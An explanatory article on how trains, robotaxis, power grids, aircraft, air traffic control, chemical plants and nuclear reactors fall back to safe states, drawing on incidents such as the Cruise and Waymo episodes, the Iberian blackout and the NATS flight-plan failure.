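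DW's *Why Germany's Deutsche Bahn will face delays for many years* (2026) says that thousands of passengers were stranded overnight. Deutsche Bahn offered hotel and taxi vouchers and opened trains as places to wait, but ABC News reports that rooms were not available everywhere and that passengers complained of a lack of information. Train companies also complained about this, and the ministry says they received only sporadic and late information from the network operator. The late hour limited the disruption, since far fewer people travel then than in the morning rush hour.

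### Was old technology to blame?

Much of the criticism concerned the state of the railway. Oliver Krischer, transport minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, called the halt "a new low in already poor operating quality". Politicians and industry groups blamed the age of GSM-R, which uses second-generation mobile phone technology from the early 1990s.

VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, says in *Ist die Bahnfunkinfrastruktur in Deutschland stabil?* that Germany's rail radio network, GSM-R, meets high safety standards but is vulnerable because it is centralised. A fault at its core can affect the whole country, whereas public mobile operators build in enough redundancy to keep nearly all faults local. The planned successor, FRMCS, runs its functions as software on many computers, so another can take over when one fails.

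Centralisation explains why the fault stopped trains across the whole country instead of in one region, but not why the backup failed to start. A newer network would also have to detect a failure before it could move the work elsewhere, and a fault that produces no error message could prevent that in the same way. VDE itself warns that public networks are not fully resilient either and cannot do everything the railway needs.

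The old system will be in use for years, and its replacement may not be complete until the mid-2030s. Deutsche Bahn has stopped replacing such components until it and the manufacturer have fixed the fault. It will do maintenance only between midnight and 04:00, and only on the twin system that is not in use. That last rule addresses the cause directly, because a mistake on the idle system leaves the other one running. In early August, the federal railway authority was still investigating.

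### A missing app in Denmark and a false order in Poland

Other countries have had large-scale halts without any fault in their tracks, signals or trains. In October 2022, trains of the Danish state operator DSB stood still for several hours after a cyberattack on a software supplier. One company's safe state triggered another's when the supplier shut down its servers as a precaution to contain the attack. Drivers lost the app that gave them information they needed, such as speed limits and track works, so the trains stopped.

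False radio commands stopped trains in several parts of Poland in 2023. Many Polish trains have a receiver that applies the emergency brake when it picks up a particular sequence of tones on an analogue radio channel, so anyone who sees a danger can stop all the trains within range. In August, someone transmitted the tones when there was no danger and stopped about 20 trains in the north-west. Similar incidents followed elsewhere over the next few days. The halts were regional because the transmitters had limited range, and service returned within hours.

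The receivers could not verify who was sending the tones. A system that checked the sender's identity would be harder to abuse, but if the check failed during a real emergency, the trains would keep going.

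## Do self-driving cars have a safe state?

A self-driving car can usually stop when something goes wrong, but it has no red signal to hold back the traffic behind it, as a stopped train does, so its safety depends on where it stops. The industry calls this stopped state the "minimal risk condition", a term that does not specify how much risk remains.

### What the standards require

Engineers describe driving automation using the levels in SAE International's *J3016* (2021). At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car must deal with failures on its own, but only within limits its designers set, such as one city in fair weather. Companies present their robotaxis as level 4.

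*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, quotes SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition as one to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from Britain's standards body, BSI, specifies a "stable, stopped condition". Both definitions require less risk, whereas a safe state under IEC 61508 must be free of unacceptable risk. A car could therefore reach a minimal risk condition that an engineer would not accept as a safe state.

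UN Regulation 157 sets rules for one type of level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver has not responded ten seconds after a request to take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping takes about 35 metres from 60 km/h and about 163 metres from 130 km/h.

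The original regulation of 2020 allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and had the car stop in its own lane. UNECE's *UN R157* (2021) proposes permitting lane changes during the stopping manoeuvre. The following year, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the amendments in WP.29's *UN R157* (2022), which raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

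ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, an international standard, classifies these manoeuvres by type. The two simplest are a straight stop and a stop in lane. Each step up in protection requires more of the car to be working:

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Where the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Straight ahead, which on a bend may be across a lane line |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and detection of the lane | In a traffic lane |
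| Pulling over | All of these, plus detection of nearby traffic and a free space | On the shoulder or at the kerb |

A car with a serious fault may therefore be able to make only the least protective kind of stop.

### Stopping in a lane

Suppose a driver approaches a stopped car at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second every second. The distance needed is

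27.8 × 2 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 120 metres

A driver who notices the stopped car only 80 metres away will hit it at about 79 km/h. At 40 km/h, the same driver needs 33 metres to stop. Stopping in lane is therefore much more dangerous on a fast road than on a city street, where its main effect is usually to block traffic.

Pulling over reduces both problems, but the car has to keep moving, often across a cycle lane or another lane of traffic, and has to detect what is around and underneath it.

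### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay still after some collisions and pull over after others. The software classified this collision as a side impact, after which the car was meant to clear the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not correctly identify or track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would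 not have driven on without checking.

In this case, staying in the lane would have been safer than pulling over. On a railway, a driver whose train has made an emergency stop needs the signaller's permission to move again. The Cruise car started moving again within seconds without human approval, based on the same faulty assessment of the collision.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The regulator said the company had not at first disclosed the second movement. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. A rule to stay still after a collision would have protected the woman, but it would also leave cars blocking traffic even after minor collisions, such as a scraped mirror.

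### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes. Many were waiting for a person to answer a question, though their own power and driving systems had not failed.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as many American states require of drivers. But sometimes the car asks remote assistance, human staff who answer its questions without driving it, to confirm that it can go. The car waits until someone answers. Waymo (2026) described what happened that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service:

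| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park cars or recall them |

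Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. These stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself, but that figure does not show how long the cars had blocked the road first.

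Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. That supports Waymo's claim that its cars usually handled these junctions. But even if each car handles most dark junctions, hundreds of cars together can still cause serious disruption.

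Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in early January, a Waymo representative refused to give the commission the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later.

### What the city's emergency services saw

In its filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, and that it could not speculate about responders' wider experience. City officials gave more detail at a hearing in March 2026. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. The authority does not say whether the delay harmed a patient.

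SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so the authority probably counted each stop as a separate vehicle. The two accounts agree better on retrievals. SFCTA reports at least 63, which is just under 4 per cent of 1,593.

Emergency staff had trouble reaching Waymo. The city's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Sam Cooper, a Waymo manager, told the hearing that the company had not performed well in this. The company also agreed with city officials that first responders were moving too many of its cars.

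Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests to remote assistance about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that cars in such an area no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark signals. But Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has for each remote operator or how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

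### How the queue for help grows

Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested several possible explanations. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wrote that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, or rejected the advice they received, or sent more requests than the staff could manage. Waymo's account supports the last of these. When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the backlog grows for as long as the excess lasts:

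backlog = (requests per hour − answers per hour) × hours

Waymo has not published its figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour, and the fleet sends 200 an hour about matters other than dark signals. During a blackout, the cars reach 2,000 dark signals an hour and send a confirmation request at 35 per cent of them, which adds 700 requests an hour. The total is 900 an hour, 300 more than the staff can answer.

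| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 55 | 275 | 27.5 minutes |

If the company then suspends service and requests fall back to 200 an hour, staff need another 41 minutes to clear the backlog. Trains also waited for a signaller or a technician, but they had stopped because of a fault or a protective shutdown, while these cars could have kept driving.

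The real backlog may grow more slowly than this because a waiting car sends no further requests, or faster because a stationary car can block others, which then ask for help too. Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order instead of answering the oldest request first.

In the example, staff can keep up as long as cars ask about no more than 20 per cent of dark signals. At 15 per cent there is no lasting backlog, but at 35 per cent hundreds of cars are waiting within an hour. A threshold like this could explain why Waymo's cars coped for five hours before many of them stopped. Reducing the number of questions to stay below the threshold can work better than hiring staff. In the example, the company would need 50 per cent more staff to handle the surge, and the extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day.

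But Waymo says it introduced confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new. Without these requests, if a car misjudges a dark junction, nobody at the company will be asked to check its decision before it enters.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic lanes across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 had stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

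Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its onboard emergency system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Another passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

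The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection to Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the cars' driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, presents a lost cloud connection as the established cause of the stops. That is plausible, because a shared connection would explain why so many cars stopped together. However, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed a cause.

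A failed connection would explain why the cars ended their trips, but not why they stopped in traffic. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. The car on the ring road eventually moved out of the way, which suggests its brakes and steering still worked.

The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The suspension kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new pilot projects or expanding to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, although Reuters could not immediately verify this. The authorities finished a safety review of the industry in late June and gradually began issuing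 permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly on quieter suburban roads.

### Fireworks and floods

San Francisco had two more episodes in 2026. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock after a fireworks show. A car with a flat battery can't leave the lane even after the traffic clears, and Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several of the Waymos ran out of charge and crews had to tow them.

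On 18 November, flooding covered two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and he could no longer reach support. Pulling over kept his car out of traffic but did not get him to his destination. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day.

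Five days later, Waymo stopped service before another storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A car at a depot is in a much better safe state than one in a flooded street. But a company can bring its fleet back to the depot in time only if it has warning, as it does with a forecast storm but not with a substation fire.

### How many stopped cars would gridlock a city?

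*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) modelled what would happen if hackers disabled many cars at once. The model treated a road as blocked when stopped cars stood across all its lanes, too close together for another car to pass between them. Two cars in neighbouring lanes were too close if their centres were within 14 metres of each other.

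On a one-kilometre road with two lanes and six stopped cars in each, there are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other. At random positions, each pair has about a 2.8 per cent chance of blocking the road. The chance that at least one pair does so is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶ ≈ 0.64

or almost two in three, even though fewer than one in twenty of the cars that would fill the road bumper to bumper have stopped.

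The researchers then applied this calculation to Manhattan's streets. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, so many streets were blocked that the network broke into separate pieces. That density is about 10 per cent of the cars the streets could hold, or around 30 per cent of those present in moderate traffic. Above it, access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply.

The estimate assumes that all the cars stop at random positions at the same moment, and that nobody moves them or drives around them on the pavement. It also ignores blockages inside junctions. Vivek and colleagues found that the formula for single roads closely matched recorded traffic positions, but no city has had a failure that could test the estimate for Manhattan.

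San Francisco was far below this threshold. The city has roughly 1,750 kilometres of streets. If a third of them were in the blackout and each had at least two lanes, then even with all 829 cars stopped at once, there would have been at most 0.7 per kilometre of lane.

Robotaxis waiting at dark signals disrupt traffic more than the model implies, because a car in a junction can block two streets and the dark signals have already reduced how much traffic can get through. Stopped cars can also cause severe local problems while the city as a whole stays connected. Even one can delay an ambulance if it blocks the route. In one simulation, 2,500 stopped cars blocked more than 70 per cent of the streets just south of Central Park, though most of Manhattan's streets stayed open.

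### Should there be a minimum standard?

In an article for Stanford CIS (2022), Smith argued that SAE should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. J3016 lets the condition vary with the type of failure, road conditions and the system's limits. Smith objected that this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that can stop always reaches it. A car that can only stop in its own lane would then qualify as level 4, although such cars have long been the standard example of level 3.

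Smith proposed separating the condition that a system can attain from the one that people should expect of it. The expected condition would be a stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes this impossible. The limits of the automated driving system would not count as an excuse:

| What happens | Where the car stops | Does it meet the expected condition? |
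|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In its lane | Yes, because no driver could have moved it |
| A blizzard makes the road impassable | In its lane | Yes, because no vehicle could get through |
| A collision with a deer destroys the sensors | In its lane | No, because the vehicle could move but the system could not guide it |

In the deer example, stopping in the lane may still be the car's best choice. Smith would not want it to drive blindly to the shoulder, but would count the outcome as a failure. A rule that simply ordered cars out of the lane could encourage the kind of manoeuvre made in the Cruise accident. Regulators could avoid this by exempting a car that may have hit someone.

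By this standard, the Waymo cars that waited in junctions during the blackout fell short wherever they could have reached a free place at the kerb, and so did the Wuhan cars if they could have pulled over. A company could argue that its cars had done all that J3016, as worded, requires. The Waymo cars might not even count as in a minimal risk condition, since they were waiting to continue their trips. Smith wrote that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label.

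Smith acknowledged that, in practice, it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. However, J3016 already relies on this distinction elsewhere.

The industry seems not to have answered the proposal directly. The main argument against it, that the right stop depends on the circumstances, is in J3016 itself. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which an industry group published nine days before the blackout, classifies stops and provides common terms for discussing them. Waymo told the California commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. Waymo also opposed a fixed limit on how long passengers wait for customer support, arguing that companies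 need flexibility as their fleets grow and their cars improve.

It is reasonable to keep the choice of manoeuvre flexible, since a broken driveshaft and a trapped pedestrian call for different responses. But the need for flexibility is a weaker reason to leave failure undefined. Without a common definition, a company can report that nearly all its stopped cars eventually drove away, while a city counts the emergency vehicles they blocked.

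China has moved closer to Smith's position. According to 数智研究社, the draft of its mandatory safety standard requires a car to handle the situation reasonably by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. The industry ministry released the standard in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). People could still argue over whether acting "reasonably" allows a car to stop in a traffic lane.

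## Which other sectors have a safe state to fall back on?

A stopped train or robotaxi can usually go without control for a while. A power grid or an aircraft in flight may need control again within seconds. Chemical and nuclear plants can go minutes or hours without it, and a patient can usually manage without an insulin pump for a few hours.

The time available also limits how people can supervise a learned controller, and on a power grid they may have less than half a minute. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes three arrangements: a person approves each important action, watches and overrides when necessary, or has no routine role. The paper accepts greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

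### Electric power: disconnecting one generator burdens the rest

A generator's safe state is disconnection from the grid, which protects the machine from damage. Disconnecting also prevents a small generator from keeping a local line live after the line has separated from the main network. But a grid stores very little energy, so other generators must immediately supply whatever the disconnected one was producing.

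On 9 August 2019, the day low frequency locked out trains around London, the trouble began with lightning striking a transmission line. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, which is routine. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), from Britain's energy regulator, describes what disconnected next:

| When | What disconnected or cut its output | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
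| Within about a second | Small generators that detected a shift in the voltage | 150 MW |
| Within about a second | Hornsea 1 wind farm, whose voltage control became unstable | 737 MW |
| Within about a second | A steam turbine at Little Barford, whose speed sensors disagreed | 244 MW |
| Soon afterwards | Small generators that detected a rapid fall in frequency | 350–430 MW |
| After about a minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford, because of high steam pressure | 210 MW |
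| When frequency reached 49 Hz | More small generators | About 200 MW |

The total came to at least 1,990 MW, and the system operator held backup for only about 1,000 MW. Most of these generators were protecting themselves. The fourth row shows how their disconnections spread. When generation is lost, the remaining machines slow down, and the frequency initially falls at

rate of fall = 50 × power lost ÷ (2 × energy stored in spinning machines)

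in hertz per second. Older small generators disconnected if the rate exceeded 0.125. Britain's spinning machines held very roughly 210,000 megawatt-seconds that afternoon. The wind farm and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, which gives a rate of 0.117. Adding the first 150 MW of small generators raises it to 0.135. On this estimate, the first group of small generators pushed the rate past the limit at which the second group disconnected. The frequency does not fall at exactly the same speed everywhere, so the calculation shows only how close the grid was to the limit.

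When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment disconnected 1.15 million customers, about 4 per cent of national demand. This stopped the fall within 200 milliseconds, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

This deliberate disconnection worked because engineers had limited how much demand it cut off. According to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, it was the first of nine stages, each of which cuts off more demand if the frequency keeps falling. The small generators had no such stages, and because thousands of them shared the same few thresholds, they disconnected together.

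Even so, when the network companies disconnected 892 MW of demand, demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, for reasons nobody fully understood. Two of the companies also reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, which could have jeopardised the recovery.

The disconnection caused little direct harm. Two hospitals lost their supply and switched to their own generators. Backup supplies at some water pumping stations did not start automatically, which disrupted running water for several thousand customers.

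### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it to bring the voltage down. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, and a plant that disconnected stopped absorbing.

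That morning, power flows had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that from 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose further. Then the disconnections began:

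| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still running. Only 24 seconds passed between the first trip and the separation from France. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch it on by hand, and about 42 per cent of that equipment's capacity was not connected.

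The plants also had very little voltage margin between normal operation and disconnection. Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants had protection set to trip earlier than the rules allowed.

Both countries then shed load automatically, as Britain had done, and the equipment worked as designed. Shedding load could not help, because disconnecting customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, explains that disconnecting either customers or power plants tends to make an overvoltage worse. Every fallback available to the grid therefore pushed the voltage higher.

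The reports differ somewhat in emphasis. EPRI's review, sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025, which suggests a weakness in the grid operator's planning. The European panel, whose members included an expert from that operator, found that several conventional power stations had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have. The two findings can both be true. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, adds that the operator had already identified the gap in the rules for renewables and was waiting for approval to close it.

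A blacked-out grid is safe for the generators but not for the people who depend on it. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, Portugal restored its grid shortly after midnight and Spain at about 04:00. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports eight confirmed deaths, seven of them in Spain, and notes that people can die in power cuts from running generators or burning fuel indoors.

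The full toll may have been higher. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 fewer to 330 more. For people aged 65 to 84, they estimated 94 extra deaths, with a narrower interval of 63 to 125. The monitoring system cannot identify causes, and the result for this age group is weaker evidence because the total is so uncertain.

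Neither investigation blames a learned controller. Fixed thresholds and simple formulas were enough to cause both cascades.

Learned software mostly advises grid operators, for example by forecasting demand, wind and sunshine, but in some battery trading systems it decides when to charge and discharge. Controllers that would run the network itself are still at the research stage. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tests one on a simulated grid that researchers use to compare methods. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes AI agents that would carry out operators' technical studies, with experts validating the results in critical cases. Expert validation suits studies that take hours, but a person could not have approved each action during the 24 seconds in Spain.

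### Aircraft in flight

An airliner in level cruise can fly for a short time without a pilot or autopilot correcting its path. Just before landing, it can do so for only a few seconds. A fighter designed to be unstable so that it can turn quickly may go out of control within a second.

Aircraft therefore have to be fail-operational. Certification rules for large airliners do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and they require catastrophic failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours, similar to the limit for European train control. To meet these rules, the Airbus A320 has seven flight control computers of several different designs, so one software error is unlikely to stop them all. If enough of them fail, the aircraft enters a degraded mode that gives the pilots more direct control and less automatic protection.

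This passes the first two tests well, because the computers check each other and, if one fails, the others take over almost at once. The third and fourth tests apply only on the ground, because an aircraft can't stop in the air. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one type of flight control computer. In late November, airlines had to correct about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again. Most needed only a few hours of software work, and airlines had dealt with nearly all of them within days. The groundings disrupted travel, but parked aircraft were in no danger.

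In military tests in 2023, learned controllers flew a modified American F-16 in mock dogfights, with pilots on board who could switch them off. Airliners do not use them for flight control. By late 2025, Europe's aviation regulator had drafted guidance for learned systems that assist a crew or work alongside it, but not for ones that fly without supervision.

### One flight plan stops the British system

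Unlike a pilot, air traffic control can keep more aircraft from taking off if it loses capacity, while controllers guide those already in the air to their destinations.

Britain had to do this on 28 August 2023, after a single flight plan shut down the computers that process flight plans. An independent panel explains the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. NATS, the company that runs the country's air traffic control, has to extract the British part of each route from the flight plan so that controllers can see it.

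The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it was valid. A European system had added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The British software found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then searched for the exit:

1. It rejected the first two candidates because they were among the added points and did not appear in the airline's original plan.
2. It tried the next point, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.
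3. It found DVL in the original plan and accepted it. But there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software detected this impossible route and shut itself down to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup, which ran the same software, took over, received the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

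Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. Controllers had a store of data for the next four hours, but it became less accurate as flights changed. NATS estimates that staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours before it has to restrict traffic. The limits on flights through British airspace tightened as the day went on:

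| Time | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | No limits |

Engineers could not fix the system by restarting it, because the faulty plan was still at the front of the queue. Each time they reconnected the computers, the plan arrived again and shut them down. More than four hours passed before NATS asked the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within half an hour.

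Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but the CAA estimates that it affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The system detected the problem and stopped in time, so it passed the first two tests. The backup failed the fourth because it ran the same software and therefore had the same errors. NATS told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware faults, and that different software would be expensive. NATS does use different software for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, where a failure would be more dangerous.

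NATS also defended shutting down instead of setting the plan aside, because the software could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many. That is a good reason to stop the first computer, but a weaker one for giving the backup the same plan. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the plan from reaching the backup.

A larger staff would have reduced the disruption. NATS calculated that about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, could process 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand. The 2023 failure cost about as much as seven to nine years of their wages, but such failures probably happen less often than that, because the system had processed more than 15 million plans without this problem. The panel agreed with NATS that the extra staff were not worth the cost, partly because more manual entry would mean more errors.

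The CAA review also found that when the regulator chooses which new systems to audit, it considers whether the fallback is safe but usually not how many flights the fallback would stop. The panel recommended giving more weight to lost capacity.

AI agents do not yet direct live air traffic in Britain. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes simulator assessments of AI agents, based on those for trainee controllers and judged by human instructors. If such an agent failed in service, a human controller would have to take over a busy sector of airspace within minutes, possibly without having followed the traffic closely.

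### Chemical plants: stopping the wrong part

In many chemical reactors, the reaction gives off heat. Turning everything off would also stop the cooling, so the fallback has to stop the reaction while keeping the cooling and often the stirring going.

The time available can be short because hotter chemicals react faster. Suppose a batch without cooling warms by 1°C a minute, and its reaction rate doubles with every 10°C. The first ten degrees take about seven minutes, the next ten less than four, and the ten after that less than two. The total time before the temperature runs away is

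10 ÷ (0.693 × initial warming rate) ≈ 14 minutes

On 19 December 2007, an operator at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, reported a cooling problem in a reactor. The reactor, whose cooling system had no backup, exploded ten minutes later, killing four people and injuring 32. A plant can gain time by adding one ingredient slowly, so that the reaction soon runs out of it once the feed valve is closed.

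Restarting after a shutdown can also be dangerous. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while workers were starting up a unit after maintenance.

Several reactors on one site often share cooling water and electricity, so a single power cut can remove the cooling from all of them. Stored chemicals may also need power to stay cool. In 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut the power used to refrigerate unstable chemicals at an Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas. The chemicals warmed up over the following days and caught fire.

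Learned controllers already act directly in this industry. In 2022, one developed with the Japanese company Yokogawa spent 35 days adjusting valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. The plant's owner adopted it permanently the next year. In 2025, Yokogawa reported that several learned controllers were working together at a Saudi gas plant. Learned software also controls the cooling in some data centres. A chemical plant normally has a separate system that shuts it down when temperature or pressure reaches a fixed limit, whatever the main controller does. This makes it easier to trust a learned controller with the valves, provided that shutting the plant down makes it safe.

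### Nuclear reactors: heat after shutdown

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in if the current stops, much like the armature of a railway's vital relay. Several sensors measure each important condition, and the reactor shuts down if enough of their readings pass a limit.

But the fuel still gives off heat, as at Three Mile Island, because it contains radioactive products of earlier fission. A standard approximation is

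decay heat ÷ full power ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat and has run for a year, this gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water it could boil away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW | 270 tonnes |
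| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW | 110 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 45 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 20 tonnes |
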